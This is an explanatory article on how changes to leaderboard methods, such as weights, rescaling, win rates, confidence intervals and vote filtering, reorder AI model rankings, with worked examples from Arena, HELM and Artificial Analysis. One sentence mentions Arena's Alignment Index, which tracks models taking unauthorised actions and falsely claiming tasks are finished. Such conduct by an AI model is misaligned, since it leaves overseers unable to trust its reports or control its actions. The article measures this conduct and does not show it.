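# How Changes in Leaderboard Methods Reorder AI Model Rankings

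## What decides the order on an AI leaderboard?

In September 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra rose to joint first place on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index within a week, although only the index had changed. An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their test scores or by how often people prefer their answers. Its maintainer, the organisation that runs it, sets the rules and often revises them. Such a revision, called a methodology change, can reorder models that have not changed. The order matters commercially. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite the Arena leaderboard when they announce a model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

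### Scores and votes

Some leaderboards rank models by their benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for marking the answers, and a maintainer can combine the results of several benchmarks into a composite index. Others rank models by pairwise votes. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) explains that votes are useful because accuracy tests cannot assess open-ended writing, where no single answer is right.

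A model's benchmark score doesn't depend on which other models are on the leaderboard, whereas a vote-based score has meaning only relative to the other models being compared. Some leaderboards combine these methods. For one of its tests, Artificial Analysis has AI models compare pairs of submissions, converts the results into ratings, and includes those ratings in its composite index.

### Who runs the leaderboards, and who pays

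Five organisations run many of the best-known leaderboards.

- Arena, earlier called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by public votes; volunteers, academic funding and sponsors sustained it at first, as Zhang (2026), in *LMArena*, recounts, and it now lives on venture capital and the sale of evaluations.
- Artificial Analysis, which publishes the Intelligence Index, is a company that sells subscriptions and commissioned benchmarking.
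- Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that merges many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, depends mainly on philanthropic grants.
- Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models and ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, has raised $400 million from investors including Salesforce, Google, Amazon and Nvidia, by Zhang's account.
- HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is an academic project at Stanford University and draws on university and research funding.

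Arena has changed the most. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. By June 2026 its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, though The Next Web notes that customers pay by usage, so the income does not recur like a subscription. In October 2026 it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

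Much of that revenue comes from companies whose models Arena ranks. Zhang names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta among Arena's primary customers and describes how laboratories test unreleased models there in confidence. This gives outsiders a reason to want the rules and data made public, though it is not evidence that money has changed any ranking. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* made public the code that computes the rankings, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) commits the company to releasing a fraction of its data. Outsiders can therefore repeat the calculation, but only on the votes Arena releases.

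### Six steps from test to rank

The maintainer first chooses the models and the questions. Arena admits only models that are generally available to the public. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of its index uses nine benchmarks and includes only the 40 hardest of the 70 physics research problems in one of them, CritPt v2. On a vote-based leaderboard, users write the questions, but the maintainer decides which conversations count. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into contests. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) notes that these requests tend to be longer and harder and involve more coding, which presumably helps models strong in those areas.

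The next factor is the harness, the software that prompts a model, gives it tools and limits, and collects its answers. The leaderboard's maintainer decides, for example, how long a model may keep working. Artificial Analysis allows 500 turns per task on AA-Briefcase, a test built from simulated office projects, and 50 on AutomationBench-AA, a test of workflows across business applications. The lower cap is more likely to cut off a model that works in many small steps. Harnesses can matter enough that Arena lists GPT-5.6 Sol twice in its coding arena, once under its plain name and once with Codex, OpenAI's coding harness.

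A program, another AI model or a person then grades the answer. One decision at this step is whether to give partial credit. AutomationBench-AA awards the share of objectives a model completes, but nothing if the model breaks a rule it was meant to follow. GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, credits a task only when the answer meets every criterion. Its 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria, or about 13 each. If one model met each criterion with a probability of 95% and another with 90%, independently, partial credit would put them five points apart. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the stronger model would pass about half the tasks and the weaker one about a quarter.

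Filtering determines which graded results count toward the ranking. In July 2025, Arena strengthened two filters. One discards surplus copies of the most common prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes. The other drops conversations in which a user tries to make a model reveal its identity, which affects less than 4%. Two months later, Arena began removing users whose voting looked statistically anomalous. The equivalent decision for a benchmark is which faulty or leaked questions to remove.

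Aggregation is the rule that combines the remaining results into one score. Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average over knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, at 25% each. Aggregation also includes converting results to a common scale. For example, an AA-Briefcase rating enters the index as (rating − 500)/2000, within fixed limits, with a weight of 15%. A lead of 100 rating points therefore adds 0.75 points to the whole index, and a different divisor would change that amount.

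Last, the maintainer decides what to display. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores of 53 each. Because it reported both scores as whole numbers, the models ranked "joint first" could have been almost a point apart.

### How votes become scores

Vote-based leaderboards need a way to compare models that may never have met. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every competitor a single strength and derives the probability of a win from the difference between two strengths. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

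P(A beats B) = 1/(1+exp(-(a-b)))

If two models have equal strengths, the exponential is 1 and each should win half the time. If A's strength exceeds B's by 0.5, exp(-0.5) is about 0.61, and A should win 1/1.61, or 62%, of their contests. To estimate the strengths, the software works backwards from the record of wins and losses, searching for the values that make that record most probable. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the fit places A above C even if A and C never competed directly.

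Chatbot Arena originally used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both competitors' ratings after each game. According to the University of Michigan, Elo has a setting for how much one win or loss moves the ratings, and the ranking can depend on that setting. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes together, so the order in which they arrived has no effect. Its main simplification is to give each model a single strength, so it cannot reproduce a cycle in which voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

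Arena publishes its scores on an Elo-like scale, where a strength difference of 1 equals about 174 points. It also adjusts the scores for the length and formatting of answers, a correction called style control. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard had 427 models and 9.2 million votes, and Arena (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points, seven ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. A seven-point lead means winning 51 contests in 100, according to the formula.

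### Intervals, ties and Arena's two ranks

A leaderboard score is estimated from a limited number of votes, and a different set of votes would give a slightly different score. A confidence interval shows this uncertainty as a range around the score, usually calculated with a method whose ranges contain the true value 95% of the time. More votes narrow the range, but halving its width takes about four times as many. In Arena's text table of mid-November 2026, a model with 3,995 votes had a margin of ±10 points, and one with 132,181 votes had a margin of ±3.

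Benchmarks have the same problem, with smaller samples. Artificial Analysis runs Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, on 66 tasks, three times each. For a model that solves half of them, the 95% margin is about ±7 percentage points if all 198 attempts are independent, and about ±12 if the three attempts at a task always have the same result. Because two models face the same tasks, the gap between their scores is usually somewhat more certain than those margins suggest. The margins cover only chance in the sample, not the effect of using a different harness, grader or filter.

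How to turn overlapping intervals into ranks is a choice of display, and Arena changed its choice on 14 November 2025. LMArena, as the company then called itself, began to show a raw rank beside a rank spread. The raw rank is simply the model's position by score, with no ties. The spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow:

- the best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval;
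- the worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper end lies above this model's lower end.

Arena treats two models as tied if their score intervals overlap. In its worked example, model C has the third-highest score of five models. Only model A's interval lies entirely above C's, so C's best possible rank is 2. All four other models have intervals whose upper ends are above C's lower end, so C's worst possible rank is 5.

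Before the change, Arena showed only the best rank in each model's spread. This favored models with few votes, because their wider score intervals extend to higher ranks. In the November 2026 table, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot ranked 24th with 1,485 ± 10 points and a spread of 9 to 50, while a Google model ranked 21st with 1,487 ± 3 and a spread of 13 to 31. Under the old rule, the same votes and scores would have put the Moonshot model 9th and the Google model 13th, reversing their order. Three models would have shared first place.

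The spread has its own bias, towards caution. Arena treats some models as tied when the difference between their scores is fairly secure, because their intervals overlap. If two independent scores each have a margin of ±4, the margin on their difference is about ±5.7. A seven-point gap exceeds that margin, even though the intervals overlap.

### Why small changes move models many places

A model's rank depends on how many models are ahead of it, not on how far ahead they are. Where scores are close together, a small gain can move a model past many others. In the mid-November table, the models ranked 32 to 50 all scored between 1,471 and 1,478 points. Seven more points, or roughly one extra win in 100 contests, would have brought the model in 50th place level with the one in 32nd. The same gain would not have moved the model in third place, which trailed the second by 11 points.

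Scores are close together throughout the upper part of the table. First and fiftieth place were 55 points apart, and by the Bradley-Terry formula the leader would beat the fiftieth-place model only about 58% of the time. A model can therefore fall 20 places even when few users would notice the difference.

Researchers use rank correlation to measure how much a change in method has reordered a whole leaderboard. It is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Spearman's version is the correlation between the models' rank numbers in the two orders. Kendall's version is the share of model pairs that kept their order minus the share that switched. Five models form ten pairs, so swapping the top two changes one pair and gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

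Kendall's correlation depends heavily on how many models it covers. Suppose a change exactly reversed Arena's ranks 32 to 50 and left the other ranks the same. The correlation would be 0.72 over the top 50 models and 0.996 over all 427. The order at the top, where most readers look, may therefore have changed completely even when a maintainer reports a correlation of 0.99. A low correlation can also mislead if the reordered models were tied to begin with.

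### Why maintainers change their methods

Benchmark leaderboards most often change their methods because of saturation, which happens when the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. If five models score between 96% and 98% on 100 questions, at most two questions separate first place from last, and errors in the answer key can determine which model leads. Harder tests spread the scores out again, but the models may not keep their old order.

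Developers can also tune models to a known test, either deliberately or by letting its questions get into the training data. Private questions make this harder. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3 of its index in September 2026, it raised the weight of tests with private tasks or answers from 40% to 45%, saying it wanted to prevent gaming, reduce saturation and match real-world work more closely. However, outsiders cannot check private questions for mistakes.

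Maintainers also find errors in their own methods. Agent Arena, Arena's leaderboard for models that carry out tasks with tools, used to score how quickly a model recovered from a failed command. The detection rules sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as failures, and missed some real errors. The formula also covered only sessions in which something had gone wrong, so a model that never failed got no credit. In October 2026 Arena replaced the rules and the formula, and reported that many models had shifted.

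New uses of models prompt the remaining changes. Arena started with chat, then opened Agent Arena in June 2026. In July it added a leaderboard for building complete web applications, and in October it added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims that a task is finished.

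## How can new weights reorder models whose scores stay the same?

A maintainer can reorder a leaderboard without running new tests by changing the aggregation rule, which determines how much each score counts toward the total. Two models with similar totals usually have different strengths, so a new rule can change which one ranks higher.

### The swap condition

Take two models, A and B. Let d1 be A's score on test 1 minus B's, d2 the same difference on test 2, and so on. Let w1, w2 and so on be the weights of the tests, which add up to 1. A's lead in the weighted average is

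lead = w1·d1 + w2·d2 + … + wn·dn

A ranks above B if this sum is positive and below B if it is negative. Moving an amount of weight t from test j to test k changes the lead by t·(dk − dj). If A leads overall and does relatively better on test j than on test k, B overtakes A once

t > lead/(dj − dk)

A swap is therefore easy when the lead is small and the two models have opposite strengths.

HELM's recent leaderboards rank models by an average with equal weights. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) is one example (CRFM, the Center for Research on Foundation Models, runs HELM). Another is HELM Long Context, which Stanford CRFM published in September 2025 and which scores 11 models on five tests of handling very long texts. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came third there, about 0.3 points out of 100 ahead of Palmyra X5, a model from the company Writer. Gemini's differences from Palmyra on the five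 tests were:

- +7 on RULER SQuAD, which hides the answer to a question among irrelevant passages;
- −2 on RULER HotPotQA, where the answer requires combining several passages;
- 0 on multiple-choice questions about a novel;
- +0.5 on summarising a novel;
- −4 on MRCR, which asks for one of several near-identical requests buried in a long conversation.

These differences add up to 1.5 points, so Gemini leads by 0.3 points when the five tests are weighted at 20% each. Gemini does best against Palmyra on SQuAD and worst on MRCR, and its margins on the two tests differ by 11 points. Moving more than 0.3/11, or about 2.7 percentage points, of weight from SQuAD to MRCR therefore puts Palmyra ahead. With SQuAD at 17% and MRCR at 23%, Palmyra leads by 0.03 points. Maintainers make larger shifts than this, such as the five points that Artificial Analysis moved in September 2026.

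If model A does at least as well as model B on every test, no choice of weights can put B ahead, because every term in the sum is zero or positive. This holds for 25 of the 55 pairs of models in the Long Context table, but for none of the pairs among the models in second to fifth place.

It would also take a large change in weights to move OpenAI's GPT-4.1 out of first place. Palmyra beats it on MRCR, but if the other four tests had equal weights, MRCR would need about 68% of the total weight for Palmyra to take the lead. GPT-4.1 also stays first when any one of the five tests is dropped. Second place is much less secure. GPT-4.1 mini keeps it in three of those five cases, but Palmyra takes it when SQuAD is dropped, and Gemini 2.0 Flash takes it when HotPotQA is dropped.

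### Rescaling changes the weights

Tests with equal weights can have unequal influence on a ranking, because a test does little to separate models that score about the same on it. In the Long Context table, each test counts for a fifth of the average. The best and worst models are 35 points apart on HotPotQA, which is worth 7 points in the average, but only 6.6 points apart on the summarising test, which is worth 1.3.

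The same thing happens with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) left out each of nine agent benchmarks in turn to see which ones its conclusions depended on. CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, stood out for having the most runs, the widest range of scores and the highest ratio of real differences to noise.

A maintainer can even out the influence of tests by rescaling their scores. Doubling every score on a test doubles the differences between models, which changes the ranking in the same way as doubling the test's weight. Adding a constant to every score on a test doesn't change the ranking.

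Hugging Face made a change of this kind in 2024. It had started the Open LLM Leaderboard after its staff struggled to reproduce published results, as Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* recounts, and wanted one place that tested models in an identical set-up. The first version averaged raw scores. For the second, according to InfoQ (2024), which interviewed the maintainer Alina Lozovskaia, Hugging Face rescaled each benchmark so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100:

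normalised score = 100 × (raw score − chance score)/(100 − chance score)

Guessing scores 25% on average on a test with four options per question. Rescaling the test so that guessing scores zero multiplies every difference between models by 100/75, which makes it a third larger. The same rescaling doubles the differences on a two-option test and doesn't change them on a test with free-form answers. The new rule therefore gives more weight to multiple-choice tests, especially those with the fewest options.

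Rescaling can be enough to swap two models. Suppose model X scores 50 on a four-option test and 60 on a free-answer test, while Y scores 57 and 52. X leads on raw averages, by 55 to 54.5. If the four-option test is rescaled so that random guessing scores 0, X has 33.3 and 60, Y has 42.7 and 52, and Y leads by 47.3 to 46.7.

The new scale makes sense because a model can score 25% on a four-option test by guessing. It is harder to tell how many places the scale moved real models. *Challenging Human-Level Models* reported very different results on the second leaderboard than on the first, but Hugging Face had replaced the benchmarks at the same time. Isolating the effect of the scale would require averaging the same models' scores on the new benchmarks under both the old and new scales.

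### Why a win rate depends on the other models

Scores are hard to average when tests use different units. HELM had this problem from its launch in 2022 because it set out to measure fairness, toxicity and efficiency as well as accuracy (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023, *HELM Lite*). There is no obvious way to convert seconds of running time into percentages of correct answers. HELM therefore ranked models by mean win rate, which compares each model's score with every other model's on each test and calculates the share of comparisons in which it has the better score.

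This rule uses only the order of the models on each test, so units no longer matter. But a model's win rate depends on its opponents, and adding a model can reverse two others. Suppose four models finish in these orders on three tests:

| Test | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A | C | D |
| 2 | B | A | C | D |
| 3 | A | C | D | B |

With only A and B on the leaderboard, B wins two of three contests and leads by 2/3 to 1/3. With all four models, each one has nine contests. A wins two on test 1, two on test 2 and three on test 3, for a win rate of 7/9. B wins three on each of the first two tests and none on the third, for 6/9. A now leads, although neither model's scores have changed and B still beats A on two of the three tests. The order changes because B, which lost narrowly to A on test 3, now also loses to C and D there. A developer could exploit this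 by entering extra models that beat a rival only on the tests where the rival is weak.

HELM's 2025 leaderboards use the mean score instead, and its software has since gone into maintenance mode, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. The ranks below show how the choice of rule affects the top five models in the Long Context table. The three rules are the mean score, an average that first rescales each test's scores so that the worst listed model gets 0 and the best gets 100, and the mean win rate with ties counting as half a win.

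| Model | Mean score | Average after stretching | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Palmyra X5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gains three places under the win rate, and GPT-4.1 mini loses three. Maverick narrowly beats GPT-4.1 mini on summaries and on MRCR, and the win rate counts a narrow win as much as a wide one. For the same reason, GPT-4.1 mini's large lead on HotPotQA loses most of its value.

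Maverick's second place also depends on the inclusion of a lower-ranked model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Maverick wins 36 of its 50 contests, and Google's larger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wins 35. The difference comes from their contests with Flash Lite, which Maverick beats on all five tests and Gemini 2.0 Flash beats on only four. If Flash Lite were not on the leaderboard, Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash would tie for second.

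MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, moved in the opposite direction from HELM. It compares models that turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) counts it among the benchmarks that average scores. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) lists it as using the Borda count, a voting method that gives a model one point for every model it beats on each test, then adds up the points from all tests.

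A Borda total is the number of contests a model has won. Dividing it by the number of contests gives the mean win rate, so the two rules always produce the same order. MTEB's rankings therefore became less sensitive to tests with unusually wide scales but more sensitive to which other models are included, a problem that HELM's newer leaderboards avoid.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule based on rankings alone can escape problems of this kind altogether. Applied to leaderboards, his theorem concerns rules that take each test's ranking of three or more models and produce an overall ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

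- It gives a consistent ranking for every possible combination of test results.
- If every test places A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- No single test dictates the overall ranking.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the tests order A and B, and not on where other models stand. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The mean win rate meets all but the last. Majority rule, which places A above B if A wins on more tests, meets the last but can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Gordienko and colleagues found an example in HELM's results for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They compared three models on formal logic by accuracy, speed and brevity. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. The researchers could produce such a cycle in 51 of the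 57 subjects by choosing suitable models and measures.

They also looked for reversals caused by adding a model. On high-school world history, they ranked 15 models by their average rank on the same three measures. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's, and Claude fell to fifth overall, behind GPT-3.5. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

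Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, because they use the size of each difference as well as its direction. Model A's lead over model B in a weighted average depends on no other model's scores, so adding models cannot change it. But someone must decide how many points on one test are worth a point on another. Rescaling each test to run from the worst listed model to the best avoids that decision, but it lets new models affect A's lead over B, since a new worst model would change the scale. Hugging Face's chance baseline avoids this problem because the score for guessing is the same whichever models are listed.

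The theorem also requires a rule that works for every possible combination of results, and real tests don't produce every combination. Gordienko and colleagues found that majority rule gave a consistent ranking in 94% of the cases they built from HELM's MMLU results, against 67% for random rankings. It did so in every case with three measures of accuracy, and in 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. The accuracy measures differ only in how strictly they match an answer to the key, which makes the perfect result less impressive. The pattern makes sense because Arrow's problem is serious when tests rank models differently and disappears when they agree.

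### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Instead of choosing weights, a maintainer can estimate them from the results. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, does this by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In the simplest version, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, set out, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

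P(correct) = 1/(1+exp(-(θ-b)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a question in place of the second model.

A common extension multiplies θ − b by a discrimination parameter, a, which describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When a is high, the chance of success rises steeply as θ passes b. Zhou and colleagues add a floor to account for lucky guesses, as Hugging Face's chance baseline does, and a ceiling for questions that even the best models sometimes miss.

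The discrimination parameters act as weights. When two models are tested on the same questions, the version with difficulty and discrimination ranks them by the total discrimination of the questions each got right. Suppose three questions have discriminations of 2, 1 and 0.8, and model X gets only the first right while model Y gets only the other two. Y has the higher accuracy, but X has the higher estimated ability because its total is 2 and Y's is 1.8.

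Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, argue for this kind of weighting because plain accuracy treats every question as equally informative. They fitted such a statistical model to the results of 2,211 language models from the second Open LLM Leaderboard. Their argument is strongest for questions that nearly every model gets right or whose answers have leaked. It is weaker for questions that measure a rare skill, because the method gives a question a low weight if success on it has little to do with success on other questions, however much users care about the skill.

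The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. It assumes that model m's score on benchmark b, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is roughly

score = 1/(1+exp(-α_b·(C_m - D_b)))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope. Software searches for the values of all three that best reproduce the known scores. The index is the fitted C_m, converted to an arbitrary published scale on which GPT-5 scores 150.

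The index's main advantage is that it can compare models that were run on different benchmarks. A plain average would penalise a model run only on hard benchmarks, whereas the index allows for their difficulty. It also limits the influence of saturated benchmarks, because the curve is almost flat where C_m is far above D_b.

However, the index doesn't satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope using the scores of all models, so adding a new model shifts those estimates and can reverse the order of two older models that took different tests.

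New weights can reorder models more easily when their scores are close. In mid-2026 data from Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with intervals of 158.4 to 170.3 and 158.2 to 169.2. Both intervals are more than ten points wide, so a 0.3-point lead gives little reason to prefer one model over the other.

### How far the order moves in practice

Zhang and Hardt measured how much changing the weights could reorder models on seven benchmarks that average scores across tests. They imagined replacing some of a test's correct answers with random ones. If half the answers are random, every expected difference between models on that test halves, which is the same as halving the test's weight. They then searched for the combination of these changes that would reorder the models most.

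The result rose with the benchmark's diversity, meaning how much its tests disagree about the order of the models (a correlation of 0.96). On the first Open LLM Leaderboard, which had six very different tests, the worst case reversed 54% of all pairs among the top 100 models. On GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older collections of similar language tests, it reversed 11% and 12%. Benchmarks that used win rates showed the same trade-off, though less clearly. On more than half of those, adding a chosen set of weaker models could move one of the leading models by at least half the length of the ranking.

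These are worst cases. The search could reduce a test to 1% of its original influence, and no sensible maintainer would choose such weights. When Zhang and Hardt required every test on the Open LLM Leaderboard to keep at least half of its influence, the share of reversed pairs fell from 54% to 13%, but one model still moved about 45 places.

The choice of models probably also exaggerates the trade-off. Zhang and Hardt kept only the top 100 of the thousands of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. A model that is weak on one test reaches the top 100 only if it is strong on another, so the tests look more opposed in this group than they are across all models. But readers also look mostly at the top of the leaderboard, so the instability there still affects them.

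*Position* (Oh, 2026) also focuses on leading models, comparing up to 20 on each of ten leaderboards in language, vision, speech and other fields. It checks whether each pair's order could be reversed by removing a fifth or less of the tests, which amounts to setting their weights to zero. On HELM's version of MMLU, 35% of pairs could be reversed this way, as could 36% on LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions. On a set of forecasting tests, the figure was 57% when the leaderboard averaged absolute errors and 75% when it averaged squared errors, with the same models and datasets. Squaring makes large errors count for much more, which gives unusual datasets more influence.

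Oh also allows the removal of whichever tests help the leader most. Even then, nearly two thirds of the pairs among the top 20 on the two language-model benchmarks would keep their order no matter which fifth of the tests a maintainer dropped. Reversible pairs were most common within the top ten. The share of reversible pairs on MMLU was about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57, presumably because the additional subjects reveal the same strengths and weaknesses in the models.

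When tests agree, even replacing all of them may change a ranking little. Stanford CRFM compared how the same models ranked on its Long Context leaderboard and on HELM Capabilities, a leaderboard of general ability, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.90. GPT-4.1 came first on both. Switching the Long Context table from mean scores to win rates moved two models by three places each. It left 47 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order, reversed five and tied three.

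Zhou and colleagues found still closer agreement when they split the questions from 11 benchmarks into two sets and ranked 12 models on each. Between zero and three of the 66 pairs of models changed order, depending on the estimation method. However, they had deliberately included several weak models, and almost any reasonable set of questions would rank DeepSeek-V3 above a model with two billion parameters.

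## Why did GPT-6 Astra reach joint first place in a week?

GPT-6 Astra rose to joint first place in September 2026 because it lost fewer points than competing models when Artificial Analysis made its Intelligence Index harder twice within four days. Astra lost 8 points, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 lost 13 and Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost 14.

| Version | Date | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
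|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 3 September | 66 | 61 | 61 |
| 4.2 | 4 September | first place | second place | 4 points below Astra |
| 4.3 | 7 September | 53 | 53 | 47 |

The scores in the first row come from pages that predate the revisions. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, the model's page at launch, lists a score of 61 and eighth place among 202 entries. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026) reproduces a post in which the maintainer gave Fable a score of 66. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable first and Astra second, but the text of the announcement doesn't give their total scores. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis gave both models a score of 53.

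Astra's eighth place was better than it sounds because the index lists a model once for each setting of its reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. A single rival could therefore take several of the seven places above Astra.

The scores in the table are for the highest effort setting, "max". Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* also compares the two models at lower settings, under a slightly later version of the index. Fable leads by 53 to 52 at "xhigh" and by 47 to 46 at "low", Astra leads by 50 to 49 at "medium", and they tie at 51 at "high". The models are within a point of each other at all four settings, so their tie for first place doesn't depend on the choice of "max". But the same setting doesn't mean the same amount of work. At "max", Fable costs $7.63 per task and Astra costs $3.26.

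Chance probably doesn't explain the original five-point gap either. VentureBeat reported in January 2026 that Artificial Analysis had run certain models repeatedly and estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1% for the index.

### What changed in the index

Version 4.2 added two tests, dropped one and changed the weight of all the others. Version 4.3 replaced two more tests without changing the weights. The table shows each test's weight in percent, including in version 5, which followed on 27 October.

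| Test | 4.1 and 4.1.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (office tasks from 44 occupations) | 20 | 10 | 10 | – |
| τ³-Banking (tool use in a banking setting) | 14 | 5 | – | – |
| AutomationBench-AA (workflows across business apps) | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | – | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 16 | 10 | 10, new edition | 10 |
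| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8 | 10 | 10 | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | – | – | – | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research workflows) | – | – | – | 15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10, refined edition |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 6 | – | – | – |
| CritPt (research physics) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10, harder subset |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge and hallucination) | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
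| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 6 | 5 | 5 | – |
| GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | – | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Share with private questions or answers | 18 | 40 | 45 | 60 |

GDPval-AA and τ³-Banking lost the most weight, falling from a combined 34% of the index to 15% on 4 September and to 10% three days later. Tests with private questions or answers rose to 40% of the index. Artificial Analysis described this as double the earlier share, but the weights of the private tests in version 4.1 add up to 18%, so the share more than doubled.

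Version 4.2 also changed how some of the remaining tests were scored. Artificial Analysis says it raised SciCode's time limit for running a program from 60 to 300 seconds so that slow but correct code would no longer fail. It also corrected the answer key of AA-LCR and reset the rating scales of GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase. Some scores may therefore have changed even on tests that kept the same questions.

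### Which tests closed the gap

On the new Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scored 59.1% and Fable 52.0%. The benchmark has a weight of 10%, so the 7.1-point difference adds 0.7 points to Astra's lead. The next table applies this calculation to all of version 4.3. It uses scores from the two September announcements and from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which compares Astra with Sol in more detail.

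| Test in version 4.3 | Weight | Adds to Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 | Adds to Astra's lead over Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | +0.7 | +1.9 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | probably +0.3 or more | +0.4 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | negative, size not stated | +0.7 |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | not stated | +2.5 |
| GDPval-AA | 10% | not stated | −0.2 |
| Other four tests | 35% | not stated | +0.3, by subtraction |
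| Total | 100% | 0 | +6 |

The figures account for almost all of Astra's new lead over Sol. The largest part comes from AA-Omniscience, where Astra's hallucination rate was 51% and Sol's was 92%. But this test was already in the old index, version 4.1.1, where it put Astra about 2.0 points ahead of Sol. GDPval-AA reduced that lead by about 0.5 points. Since the two models had equal totals in that version, Astra must have trailed Sol by about 1.5 points across the other seven tests.

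Version 4.3 no longer included three of those seven tests, and the remaining four slightly favoured Astra. That accounts for about 1.9 of the six points that Astra gained on Sol. The four new tests account for 3.4, and the new weights of AA-Omniscience and GDPval-AA account for the other 0.7. These estimates use rounded scores and assume that the gaps on AA-Omniscience and GDPval-AA were the same under both versions.

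The comparison with Fable has more gaps. For AutomationBench-AA, the announcement gives scores for Astra (68.5%) and two other rivals (66.7% and 62.2%), but not for Fable. If those rivals came second and third, Fable scored at most 62.2%, and Astra gained at least 0.3 index points on it. The announcement does report that Astra completed 41.6% of workflows perfectly and Fable 32.1%, but the index uses a different measure that gives partial credit.

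The GDP.pdf figure comes from version 4.2, in which Astra scored 33.2% and Fable 26.2%. Version 4.3 changed how the test handles oversized images, and the later page gives Astra's score as 31%. Astra's lead over Fable may have changed too.

AA-Briefcase, the heaviest of the new tests, worked in Fable's favour. Fable and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led it, with Astra behind them.

Astra had to close a five-point gap with Fable. The three new tests that favoured Astra closed roughly two points of it, but AA-Briefcase offset some of that gain. Most of the change must therefore have come from the older tests, which put Astra five points behind under version 4.1.1 and about two or less under version 4.3.

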